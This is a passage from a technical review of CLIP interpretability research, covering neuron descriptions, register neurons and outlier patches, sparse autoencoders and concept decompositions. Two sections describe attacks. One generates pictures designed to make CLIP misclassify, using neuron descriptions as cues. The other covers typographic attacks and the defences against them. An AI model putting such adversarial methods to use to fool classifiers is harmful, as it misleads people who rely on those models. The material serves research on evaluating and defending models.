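A neuron's direction r lies in the joint space, so text vectors can approximate it. Gandelsman and colleagues find this approximation with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm for writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large pool. It picks the text that best matches r, subtracts that text's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. After each pick, it recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far. TEXTSPAN instead selects phrases that explain how a head's output varies between pictures.

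Suppose r is (1.2, 0.5), and the pool contains "yacht" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are 1.2 and 1.12, so the algorithm picks "yacht" with a weight of 1.2, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.5). It then adds "car" and recalculates both weights. The result is 0.825 × "yacht" + 0.625 × "car", which equals r. The weight of "yacht" falls because "car" now accounts for part of the same direction.

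The researchers tried pools of the 10,000 and 30,000 most common English words, as well as about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written for the ImageNet categories. They replaced each neuron's direction with its approximation, using 4 to 128 texts per neuron, and measured accuracy again. With 128 texts, accuracy approached that of the original model. Full descriptions did better than single words when there were few texts per neuron, but this advantage disappeared as the number grew.

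High accuracy with 128 texts isn't strong evidence that the texts describe the neuron. The joint space of this model has 512 dimensions, and an algorithm that can choose from thousands of texts will closely approximate many vectors in it, whatever those vectors represent. People also tend to read only the first few texts. The table shows some of the top four texts from each pool for three neurons in layer 9. A minus sign marks a text with a negative weight.

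| Neuron | Image descriptions | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Picture with falling snowflakes", − "Picture with a bucket in a construction site" | "snowy", "frost", "advent" |
| 391 | "Image with a traditional wooden sled", "Image with a wooden cutting board" | "woodworking", "cedar", − "swelling" |
| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "yacht", "cabriolet", "motorhome" |

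The descriptions of neurons 4 and 391 from the two pools mostly agree on snow and wood. Neuron 2914 pushes the image vector towards both yachts and cabriolets, and its description from the other pool adds pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. For neuron 974, "Photograph taken during a race" has a negative weight, but "races" has a positive one in the other pool. The direction may have been reversed between the two runs, because a principal component has no natural sign, but the example is still a reason to be careful with the signs.

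Some of the odd mixtures may come from the algorithm. It chooses each new text to match what the earlier ones left over, which favours texts unlike those already chosen. Gentile and colleagues found the same problem with directions in CLIP's heads, so SITH also favours concepts that resemble each other. Listing only the concepts most similar to a direction gave coherent lists that missed much of it, and adding more concepts hardly helped. No method reproduced every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts.

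The pictures on which neuron 2914 has the largest second-order effects provide separate evidence, since they show both cars and boats. Researchers disagree about what such mixtures mean, as a later section discusses.

Such a description also differs from the labels in the 2021 catalogue, which record what activates a neuron. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, point out that a neuron that activates strongly for a concept may not push the prediction towards it, and that even a negative activation can favour a concept. They call the second-order method specific to CLIP because it needs an output space that contains text. For other vision models, they train a linear map from activations into CLIP's space, using both the input pictures and the model's predictions. This makes such descriptions possible for an ordinary classifier, but they then also depend on the trained map.

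### Pictures designed to mislead CLIP

If a neuron pushes CLIP's output towards two unrelated things, CLIP may mistake a picture of one for the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to design misleading pictures without changing individual pixels or adding written words. In their illustration, "elephant" is a cue for "dog", so they generate a picture of a cat with an elephant, hoping CLIP will choose "dog" over "cat".

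To find such cues, they subtract the text vector of the right category from that of the wrong one. The difference, v, is the direction that turns the right answer into the wrong one. They then select the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most closely aligned with v, and score every word j in the pool:

score(j) = Σₙ γ(j, n) (v · rₙ)

Here γ(j, n) is the word's weight in the description of neuron n. If v · rₙ is 0.2 and "elephant" has a weight of 1.5, the neuron adds 0.3 to the score of "elephant".

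The researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model LLaMA 3 and told it to write picture descriptions that name the right category, use as many of the words as possible and avoid the wrong category. An image generator then made ten pictures for each of ten descriptions. The researchers removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong category or lacked the right one, and ran the experiment three times.

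The table compares the method with three alternatives. One used 100 random neurons, and another described neurons by their indirect effects. The third ignored neurons and took the words whose text vectors were most similar to v. For each method, the table shows how many pictures out of 100 CLIP misclassified on average when choosing between the two categories.

| True category → wrong answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
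|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

This experiment tests the neuron descriptions by using them to predict CLIP's errors on pictures that did not exist yet, which is harder than writing a plausible description after looking at a neuron's top pictures. The method based on similar words used the same text encoder, language model and image generator, but not the neurons. The comparison therefore shows that the neuron descriptions contain information about CLIP's mistakes that the text encoder alone does not supply.

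The evidence is stronger for some pairs than others. For dogs and deer, the three runs gave almost the same result, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For birds and frogs, the second-order method led by only three pictures, and the standard deviations were 4.5 for that method and 2.9 for similar words.

Most of the pictures did not mislead CLIP. More than three quarters failed even for dogs and deer, and at least 92% failed for every other pair. A picture may fail because a neuron's description was wrong or because the image generator left out the crucial object. Gandelsman and colleagues mention that a neuron may also stay inactive when other neurons push towards something else, which their formula cannot predict because it adds up neurons separately. The success rate combines all these causes, so it does not measure how accurate the descriptions are. The researchers suggest using such attacks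 to evaluate interpretation methods, but this works only for comparing methods that use the same generators.

Filtering by hand was necessary because CLIP is right to answer "deer" when a picture really contains a deer. But generated pictures can be ambiguous, and the paper doesn't mention a check by a second person. With only five or six successes in 100, a few doubtful cases could noticeably change the result.

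Each picture also contains several cues, so a success does not confirm that any particular one works. Heatmaps for some examples do show that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer and the true subject, such as the horse, contributed least.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to other models, since ViT-B/32 is small. *From What to How* (2025) looks for the causes of CLIP's errors on existing pictures by flagging components that contribute unusually strongly to confident wrong answers. A person then inspects those components. In that study, larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true members of a category from misleading pictures.

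### Outlining objects

The neurons can also locate an object, because each has a separate activation on every patch. To outline a dog, Gandelsman and colleagues choose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions align most closely with the text vector for "dog" and average their activations on each patch. They then rescale the averages to between 0 and 1 and mark everything above 0.5 as part of the dog.

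On ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for their earlier method based on heads and 69.6% for raw attention weights. The neurons cover more of an object than the heads, which tend to pick out its most distinctive parts. The improvement over heads is small, and this is a weaker test of the descriptions than the misleading pictures are, because the chosen neurons only need to be active on the object. A neuron for both yachts and cabriolets can still outline a yacht.

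The neuron descriptions can also be combined to describe a whole picture. The researchers added up the words from all the neurons with unusually large effects for that picture, and the top words related to the objects and places shown. To their surprise, the top word usually came from only one or two neurons. If many neurons encode the same concept, more of them would be expected to contribute the same word, although the algorithm may have assigned different but related words to similar neurons.

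### Pairs of neurons and heads in ResNet models

CLIP's ResNets have a shorter path to the output, because only the attention pooling follows the last convolutional block. Bu and Gandelsman treat each pair of a neuron and a pooling head as a separate unit, which gives about 147,000 pairs in RN50x16. Restricting each pair to one direction does not reduce accuracy, whereas restricting each neuron to one direction does.

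They present this as an empirical finding, but it follows from the arithmetic. A pair's contribution is

(Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ) × fixed vector

where zᵢ is the neuron's value at location i and αᵢ is the head's attention weight. The bracket is a single number, so the contribution always lies along the same line. The same was true of each head in the toy example above, where only the sum over both heads could change direction. The result confirms that a neuron can have different effects through different heads, but it says little about how understandable the pairs are.

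The arithmetic does not determine how unevenly the pairs contribute. When the researchers kept the 20% of pairs with the largest contributions and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by only about five points. Keeping the top 10% of pairs preserved nearly 38 points more accuracy than keeping the top 10% of whole neurons.

Pairs can be more specific than neurons, as with the pair for butterflies on clothing. But the first terms in that pair's text description are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothing. Bu and Gandelsman had to find such cases by comparing pictures, with ChatGPT's help.

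Many pairs also remain polysemantic. The researchers measured how similar the top ten pictures were for each pair and each neuron. The pictures were closely related for far more pairs than neurons, but there are 48 times as many pairs, so this count does not show that a typical pair is easier to understand than a typical neuron.

The pairs helped somewhat in outlining objects in pictures that contain several categories. The usual score divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area and averages over categories. It rose from 22.8% with the best earlier method for CLIP's ResNets to 26.2%, while the best method for vision transformers reached 40.1%. Reaching 26.2% took 20,000 pairs per category. With 100 pairs, the score was 20.0%, so a few well-chosen pairs do not capture a category.

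Bu and Gandelsman also used pairs to monitor changes in Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of cars from different model years. For a word such as "yellow", they selected the five pairs whose directions matched it best and measured how much these contributed to each image vector. The contributions followed the actual share of matching cars over the years, with an average correlation of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Running the model once per photograph gives the contributions of all the pairs, so the same data can be used to check for many other changes. For a change that someone already suspects, it would be simpler to compare each photograph with a caption such as "a yellow car".

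## The few neurons that produce abnormal image patches

The methods described so far treat a neuron or an attention head as a sign of something in the picture. A handful of neurons in CLIP's vision transformers instead give a few patch tokens abnormally large norms, usually in empty parts of the background. Later layers depend on those tokens.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described the problem in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, before anyone had found the neurons. They noticed it in attention maps, which show how much weight the class token gives to each patch. People use these maps to see which parts of a picture a model relies on. In many vision transformers, including OpenCLIP's, the maps had a few bright spots on plain background that stood out more than the object.

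The team took most of its measurements on DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from images without captions, and computed the norm (vector length) of each patch token. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150, which is about six patches in an image divided into 256. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

### Memory for the whole picture

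Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. A classifier could identify an ordinary patch's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were better for recognising the picture as a whole. On a set of aircraft types, one outlier token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token and 87.3% for the class token. The gap between outlier and ordinary tokens was much smaller on ImageNet, where outliers gave 69.0% and ordinary tokens 65.8%.

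The researchers concluded that the model learns to identify patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole picture. They therefore gave the model spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose. A register has a learned starting value, takes part in attention like any other token and is discarded at the end. Adding four registers increases computation by less than 2%. When the researchers trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches.

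CLIP gained little from registers. Training an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with them raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 59.9% to 60.1%, and raised the overlap score for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category, from 26.6% to 26.7%. With LOST, a method that finds the main object in a picture without any labels, registers raised the success rate on one set of photographs from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP.

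LOST probably had little to gain from registers in OpenCLIP because it used the tokens' "values" there, which an attention head computes by multiplying each token by a matrix and then passes on. This matrix seems to filter out the abnormal part of an outlier.

### Finding the neurons

Learned registers require retraining a model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause of the abnormal patches inside already trained models. Working mainly with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they recorded the largest patch norm after each attention layer and MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6, and the class token's attention to individual patches rose immediately afterwards.

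They then compared how active that layer's neurons were on the largest outlier and on a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the outlier. Maps of these neurons' activations matched the positions of all the outliers in a picture, not only the largest.

An automated search finds such neurons. It marks every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for this model), averages each neuron's activation over the marked patches across many pictures, and returns the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues searched only the layers before the jump, where a change can still affect whether outliers form, and kept the top ten. They call these register neurons.

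This correlation doesn't show that the neurons cause the outliers, so the researchers tested this by moving the neurons' activations. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set its activations on all other patches to zero. For example, to move the outlier to the last of four patches, they would change activations of 0, 8, 1 and 0 to 0, 0, 0 and 8. The chosen patch became the outlier and drew the class token's attention, while the norms of the other patches stayed low. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

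The same procedure had little effect with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high activations. The direction in which a neuron writes to the residual stream must therefore matter, not just how strongly it activates. Unlike random neurons, the register neurons that the team inspected all write strongly to the same few positions in the token's vector.

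This is unusually direct evidence about what neurons in CLIP do. The hypothesis correctly predicts where an outlier will appear for patches the researchers picked at random, and nobody has to judge whether a verbal label fits.

### One added token

The researchers next moved the activations from the image patches to one added token, which starts as a list of zeros. They copied each register neuron's highest activation to this token and set the neuron's activations on all other tokens to zero. The high norm and the attention shifted to this untrained register, and the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps. Using more than one such register made almost no difference.

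The table gives results in per cent. In the first two tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's output. The third test turns the attention map into an outline of the object, and the fourth applies LOST to the photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The segmentation and outline scores measure overlap with the correct areas.

| Test | OpenCLIP, before → after untrained register | DINOv2, no register | DINOv2, trained registers | DINOv2, untrained register |
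|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 77.4 → 77.5 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation | 40.2 → 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Outline from attention map | 34.7 → 40.0 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Finding the main object | 30.8 → 30.9 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% in ViT-B/16 and 76.4% in ViT-L/14. This is a stricter check than the first row, because zero-shot classification uses no new classifier that could adapt to a shifted image vector.

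In DINOv2, the untrained register achieved most of what trained registers do at finding objects. CLIP couldn't be tested the same way because nobody had released an OpenCLIP model with trained registers. The closest substitute is the pair of models from 2023, in which trained registers also changed little.

CLIP's only clear gain is in outlining objects, and even there the overlap score rose while pixel accuracy, the share of pixels classified correctly, fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. Trained registers had the opposite effect in DINOv2, lowering the overlap score but raising pixel accuracy from 87.6% to 91.4%. Cleaner attention maps are easier to read, but these results don't establish that they outline objects better.

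### Why the outliers cannot simply go

When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without adding a token, zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Later layers evidently depend on having an outlier somewhere, so the outliers are not only a defect.

One probable reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when an image contains nothing useful to the head, the weight must go to some token. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), which reviews earlier research on such tokens, reports that their values are close to zero, so attention to them adds almost nothing to the head's output. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on an outlier with a value of zero and 0.1 on the ordinary patches. Removing the outlier increases both the weights on the ordinary patches and the head's output tenfold.

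A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept the register neurons at zero but gave every attention head an extra fixed entry that it could attend to. They computed this entry by averaging the untrained register over 1,000 pictures. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

This result weakens the idea that the outliers act as a memory. CLIP classified just as well with an average over 1,000 pictures, which contains nothing specific to the picture being classified. The outliers do contain information about the whole picture, as the 2023 classifiers showed, and in DINOv2 the untrained register contains it too. But a classifier can extract information that the model never uses. At least for zero-shot classification, the outliers seem to serve mainly as a place for CLIP to put unused attention. Other tasks may depend on their contents.

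### In a multimodal language model

Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. They selected 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons and moved their activations to an added token, which they did not pass on to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after this change, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points.

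Without the register, some of the language model's attention went to outliers in the background of the picture. Adding the register made the attention maps easier to interpret. In one example, a question about the man closest to the camera, the cleaner map showed that the model's attention was on the wrong part of the picture. This could help explain why an answer is wrong, but the evidence consists of selected pictures.

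*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that when an outlier image token was removed in some multimodal models, the attention it had received moved to a similar token in the text rather than to the object in question. The answers hardly changed. A cleaner attention map therefore doesn't mean the model is using the picture better.

### Hiding text behind an outlier

Since outliers lose local detail, moving one onto a patch should hide what the patch shows. The team tested this with typographic attacks on OpenAI's CLIP. They used a text detector to find the largest piece of writing in each picture from RTA-100, then moved the outliers onto it. The attacks' success rate dropped from 50.5% to 7.5%.

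Replacing the text with the area's average colour worked equally well, at 7.6%. As with *Dyslexify*, the result is more useful as evidence than as a defence. It suggests that the lost detail is not kept elsewhere in the model, since CLIP would otherwise still have responded to the word.

### Replications and objections

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the 2023 experiments and confirmed most of the findings. In OpenCLIP's base model, a classifier reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet with an outlier token and 59.2% with an ordinary patch token. They also found at least as many outliers in this model as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so model size alone does not explain the outliers. Some bright spots in attention maps had normal norms, so a search based on norms would miss them. Researchers still do not know why training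 produces outliers.

In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had success with the neuron-level method. They applied it to SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, and trained an image generator on the encoder's output. The generator's FID, a measure of how far its pictures are from real ones, improved from 5.89 to 4.63. In a larger SigLIP2 model, the outliers formed two separate groups, and the first search removed only one, so they had to search again to remove the other. The list of neurons from a first search may therefore be incomplete.

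*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) disputes that outlier patches hold information about the whole picture. In DINOv2-small, the outlier features that Varma and colleagues examined mostly related to background texture, and removing the five most active ones changed the model's patch representations by only 0.31%. But they may have studied ordinary patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in DINOv2-small, and Varma and colleagues labelled the top 2.37% of patches by norm as outliers, a share taken from a much larger model.

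A more serious objection is that large norms are only a symptom. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, checked whether the patch most similar to the class token lies on the main object. In an OpenCLIP vision transformer it did in 39.8% of pictures, against 53.9% in a CLIP ResNet. Trained registers removed the large norms but lowered the transformer's figure to 37.6%. The researchers argue that training on whole images lets a transformer spread information about the object into many background patches. Changing how the model forms its class token during training raised the figure to 50.1%. The same change raised the overlap score of CLIP's ViT-B/16 on one segmentation test from 49.0% to 75.0%. They did not test untrained registers, which are unlikely to fix a problem that trained ones leave in place.

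A little training may be a reasonable compromise. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) added registers to an already trained CLIP model and trained them together with a small part of its weights. The training target was the model's own output, averaged over shifted and flipped copies of each picture. The average score on eight segmentation tests rose from 32.2% to 41.9%. Methods that only modify CLIP's last attention layers, with no training, reached about 40%, so most of the gain doesn't require registers.

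Chen and colleagues also report that abnormal patches in OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP generally have lower norms than their neighbours, contrary to the other studies. They may have measured something different, since their CLIP model outputs the values from the last attention layer, where OpenCLIP seems to filter out the abnormal part.

### A function that a label would miss

Jiang and colleagues conclude that not every neuron represents a feature, and that comparing activations with image content cannot reveal register neurons. The second claim is slightly too strong. Register neurons are active mainly on plain background, so their dataset examples would probably show sky and bare walls, and a researcher might label them "plain background". The label would fit the pictures, but nobody could tell from it that accuracy falls by almost 16 points without these neurons. Matching a neuron's output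 to phrases has the same weakness.

The label also would not predict which part of the background becomes an outlier. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) cropped the same picture twice, shifting the second crop one patch across and one down, and compared the area that both crops share. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to outliers moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. The patches in the shared area were identical in both crops, so what a patch shows cannot by itself determine whether it becomes an outlier. The paper also uses this instability to identify sparse-autoencoder features that carry information about the whole image.

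## Sparse autoencoders: learned features in place of neurons

Some of CLIP's neurons, such as the one for both yachts and cabriolets, fit no single label. If superposition is the cause, the network's features are directions that each combine many neurons. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for those directions, first in language models and then in CLIP. An SAE is a small second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. People then label these features instead of the neurons.

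### How an SAE works

Researchers run many pictures through CLIP and record a vector v at one point in the network, such as a token in the residual stream after a certain layer. The SAE's encoder turns v into a much longer list of numbers z, called the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of v:

z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = D z + b

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the offset b. The function σ is usually ReLU. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction.

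A loss with two terms makes the code sparse:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most features to zero. Many SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose that b is zero, that v has only two numbers, and that the SAE has learned three features: "dog" at (1, 0), "grass" at (0, 1) and "park" at (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of v with each direction, which for v = (1.2, 1.6) gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If all three features stayed active, the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), which is twice too long. With k = 1, only "park" stays active, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals v exactly. "Dog" and "grass" together could also reproduce v exactly, but their activations add up to 2.8 instead of 2, so the penalty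 also favours "park".

Both ways of enforcing sparsity have drawbacks that *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) sets out to avoid. The penalty shrinks activations. If λ is 0.4 in the example, the correct activation of 2 for "park" gives a loss of 0.80, all from the penalty, while an activation of 1.8 gives a lower loss of 0.76 (0.04 from squared error and 0.72 from the penalty). The top-k rule imposes the same number of features on simple and complicated pictures. If k is 1 and a picture contains a dog and grass in equal measure, with the vector (1, 1), the rule keeps only "park", which has the largest dot product, 1.4. The decoder then returns (0.84, 1.12), with a squared error of 0.04, or 2% of the vector's squared length. The reconstruction is good, but "dog" is missing from the code even though the picture contains one.

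### Scoring features for a single meaning

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted a number for how narrowly a feature responds. They trained SAEs on ImageNet pictures at several points in CLIP's ViT-L/14. Their MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the feature:

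MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

Here aₙ is the feature's activation on picture n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of pictures n and m according to another model, DINOv2. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but scores as high as the paper's are possible only if you divide by the total weight. Suppose three pictures have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the similarity is 0.9 for the first and second, 0.1 for the first and third, and 0.2 for the second and third, the score is 0.76.

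The researchers checked the score against people's judgment. They showed 71 online workers the top 16 pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was slightly better than chance when the two units' scores were close, and above 90% when they were far apart.

On this measure, features scored far higher than what the paper calls CLIP's neurons. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Average feature scores were much lower, between 0.03 and 0.23 depending on the layer and the SAE. The perfect scores come mostly from the widest SAEs. A perfect score requires nearly identical pictures, so some of those features may just respond to duplicates.

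The comparison with neurons is also less informative than it looks. The original units in this study are single coordinates of the class token or the final image vector, not MLP neurons, and there is little reason to expect one coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. The score also penalises any unit that is active on most pictures. If the three pictures above had activations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the score would be 0.41, close to the plain average similarity of 0.40. For a coordinate that takes both positive and negative values, rescaling gives ordinary pictures a middling weight, so the coordinate would score low even if its few strongest pictures all showed the same thing. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model, the original units averaged 0.48 and the features between 0.52 and 0.63.

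The more features an SAE may use for each picture, the better it reconstructs the image vector and the lower its features score:

| Features per picture | Variance reconstructed (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9 | 0.07 |

### Several levels of detail at once

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to escape this trade-off with a hierarchical design called a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. During training, they applied the top-k rule repeatedly to the same code, doubling k each time, and added up the reconstruction errors. The few strongest features therefore had to roughly reconstruct the vector on their own, while the weaker ones filled in detail. After training, they dropped the top-k rule so that each picture could use as many features as it needed. Pach and colleagues also used a Matryoshka SAE, but theirs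 nests groups of features within the dictionary instead of nesting the active features.

On the image vectors of ViT-L/14, one version with 6,144 features left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2% for an SAE limited to 64 active features. The paper describes its code as about 80% sparse, but the 17% of features active in this version still amount to more than 1,000 per picture, which is too many for anyone to read in full and more than the 768 numbers in the image vector itself. The hierarchical training helps a reader who looks only at the strongest features, because the reconstruction keeps improving as more are added, whereas an SAE trained with a fixed number of active features stops improving soon after that number.

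The researchers named features by matching each one's direction with the text vectors of a vocabulary and checking the matches. They validated 140 names, including "smile", "trio" and "germany", covering about 2% of the features. Other features may represent things that have no simple word, or may only help with reconstruction.

These named features can be used to edit an image vector. Strengthening "germany" brought a German police car into the search results for an Irish one. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors to predict the gender label in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" for a portrait of a woman moved the prediction towards male, and strengthening "blonde" for a portrait of a man moved it towards female. These shifts show what the added classifier relies on, which may differ from what CLIP uses to match pictures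 with captions.

### Steering CLIP with features

If a feature has a clear meaning, raising or lowering it should change CLIP's output in a predictable way. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested this on ViT-B/32 in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Their SAEs turn each token in the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers, into 49,152 features. Typically, 300 to 700 of these are active on an image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in similar SAEs for the language model GPT-2.

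For each feature, the team set its activation to a very high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a list of 5,000 words. They squared the change for each word and summed the results. If all the probability moves evenly to n words, the sum is about n × (1/n)² = 1/n. A feature counts as steerable if its sum is above 0.10, the value for about ten words. Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. The measure ignores whether the words are related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can pass.

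A similar share of the original units, which are again coordinates of the residual stream, passed, but the SAE has 64 times as many units. In samples of a quarter of each, the original units could promote about 50 of the 5,000 words and the SAE features about 550. The paper presents this as a tenfold advantage, but each feature adds fewer new words on average than an original unit does.

Joseph and colleagues next removed spurious cues by setting to zero the features that were more active on pictures with the cue than on pictures without it. On CelebA, the task was to predict the gender label and the cue was blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, or to 86.7% when they accepted a loss of up to four points in other groups. The scores move in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests a group of 180 photographs, so the first gain would be about six photographs. On Waterbirds, worst-group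 accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they accepted the same loss in other groups.

The results for misleading text were better. The researchers compared pictures with and without added words and selected 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total. Switching these off lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three sets of photographs with misleading labels. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the category name in the caption.

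| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features off | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

On its own, the SAE beat Defense-Prefix on only one set, by one point, although the paper claims state-of-the-art results. Combining the two did best because the SAE changes the image encoder and Defense-Prefix changes the captions.

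Steering SAE features also works when the CLIP encoder is part of a larger model. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between the image encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Lowering the activations of features for knives and laptops made the model leave those objects out of its descriptions.

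For a broader test, they asked LLaVA for a one-word description of the image and used CLIP to measure how similar that word was to the feature's top pictures. With a white image, steering 1,000 features one at a time raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of ImageNet pictures and category names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the gain was about half the gap between them. This is good evidence that the features can control LLaVA's answers, but weaker evidence about how LLaVA normally produces them, because the researchers set the features to a fixed high value on every patch, whatever the picture showed.

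Steering can work without someone choosing a concept. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that strengthens the SAE features most active in a picture, without using labels. The method raised CLIP's accuracy on all three datasets tested with ViT-L/14, though by less than with the smaller ViT-B/16.

### Words instead of learned features

An SAE's features have no names at first. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the opposite approach and started from the names. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out, SpLiCE has a fixed dictionary made of CLIP's own text vectors, so it doesn't have to learn one. The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions. For each picture, SpLiCE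 finds the weights w that minimise

‖C w − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where z is the image vector and the columns of C are the text vectors. This is the same combination of reconstruction error and penalty as in an SAE. Like SITH, the method first subtracts the average image vector and the average text vector. It rules out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

SpLiCE kept much of the zero-shot accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 while using 5 to 20 words per picture. It did worse on ImageNet, where the vocabulary doesn't cover many of the animal categories, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the category names helped considerably. However, the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors built from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic "noise". It could also include meaningful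 properties that no short phrase in the vocabulary describes, and the accuracy tests wouldn't detect the loss of properties that don't affect how pictures are categorized.

The method is useful for summarising a dataset. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the category "woman". The researchers found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet, the monarch butterfly was associated with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures in that category contained purple flowers. People can confirm both findings by looking at the pictures, without trusting the decomposition.

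SpLiCE also allows edits. Deleting the words for glasses from its descriptions of CelebA portraits lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on the gender label fell only from 97% to 96%. Random guessing may not be far below 69%, but the edit clearly left some information about glasses in place or removed it from only some pictures. An SAE can discover a feature that nobody thought to name, which SpLiCE can't do, but SpLiCE's concepts stay the same across studies that use the same vocabulary and CLIP model.

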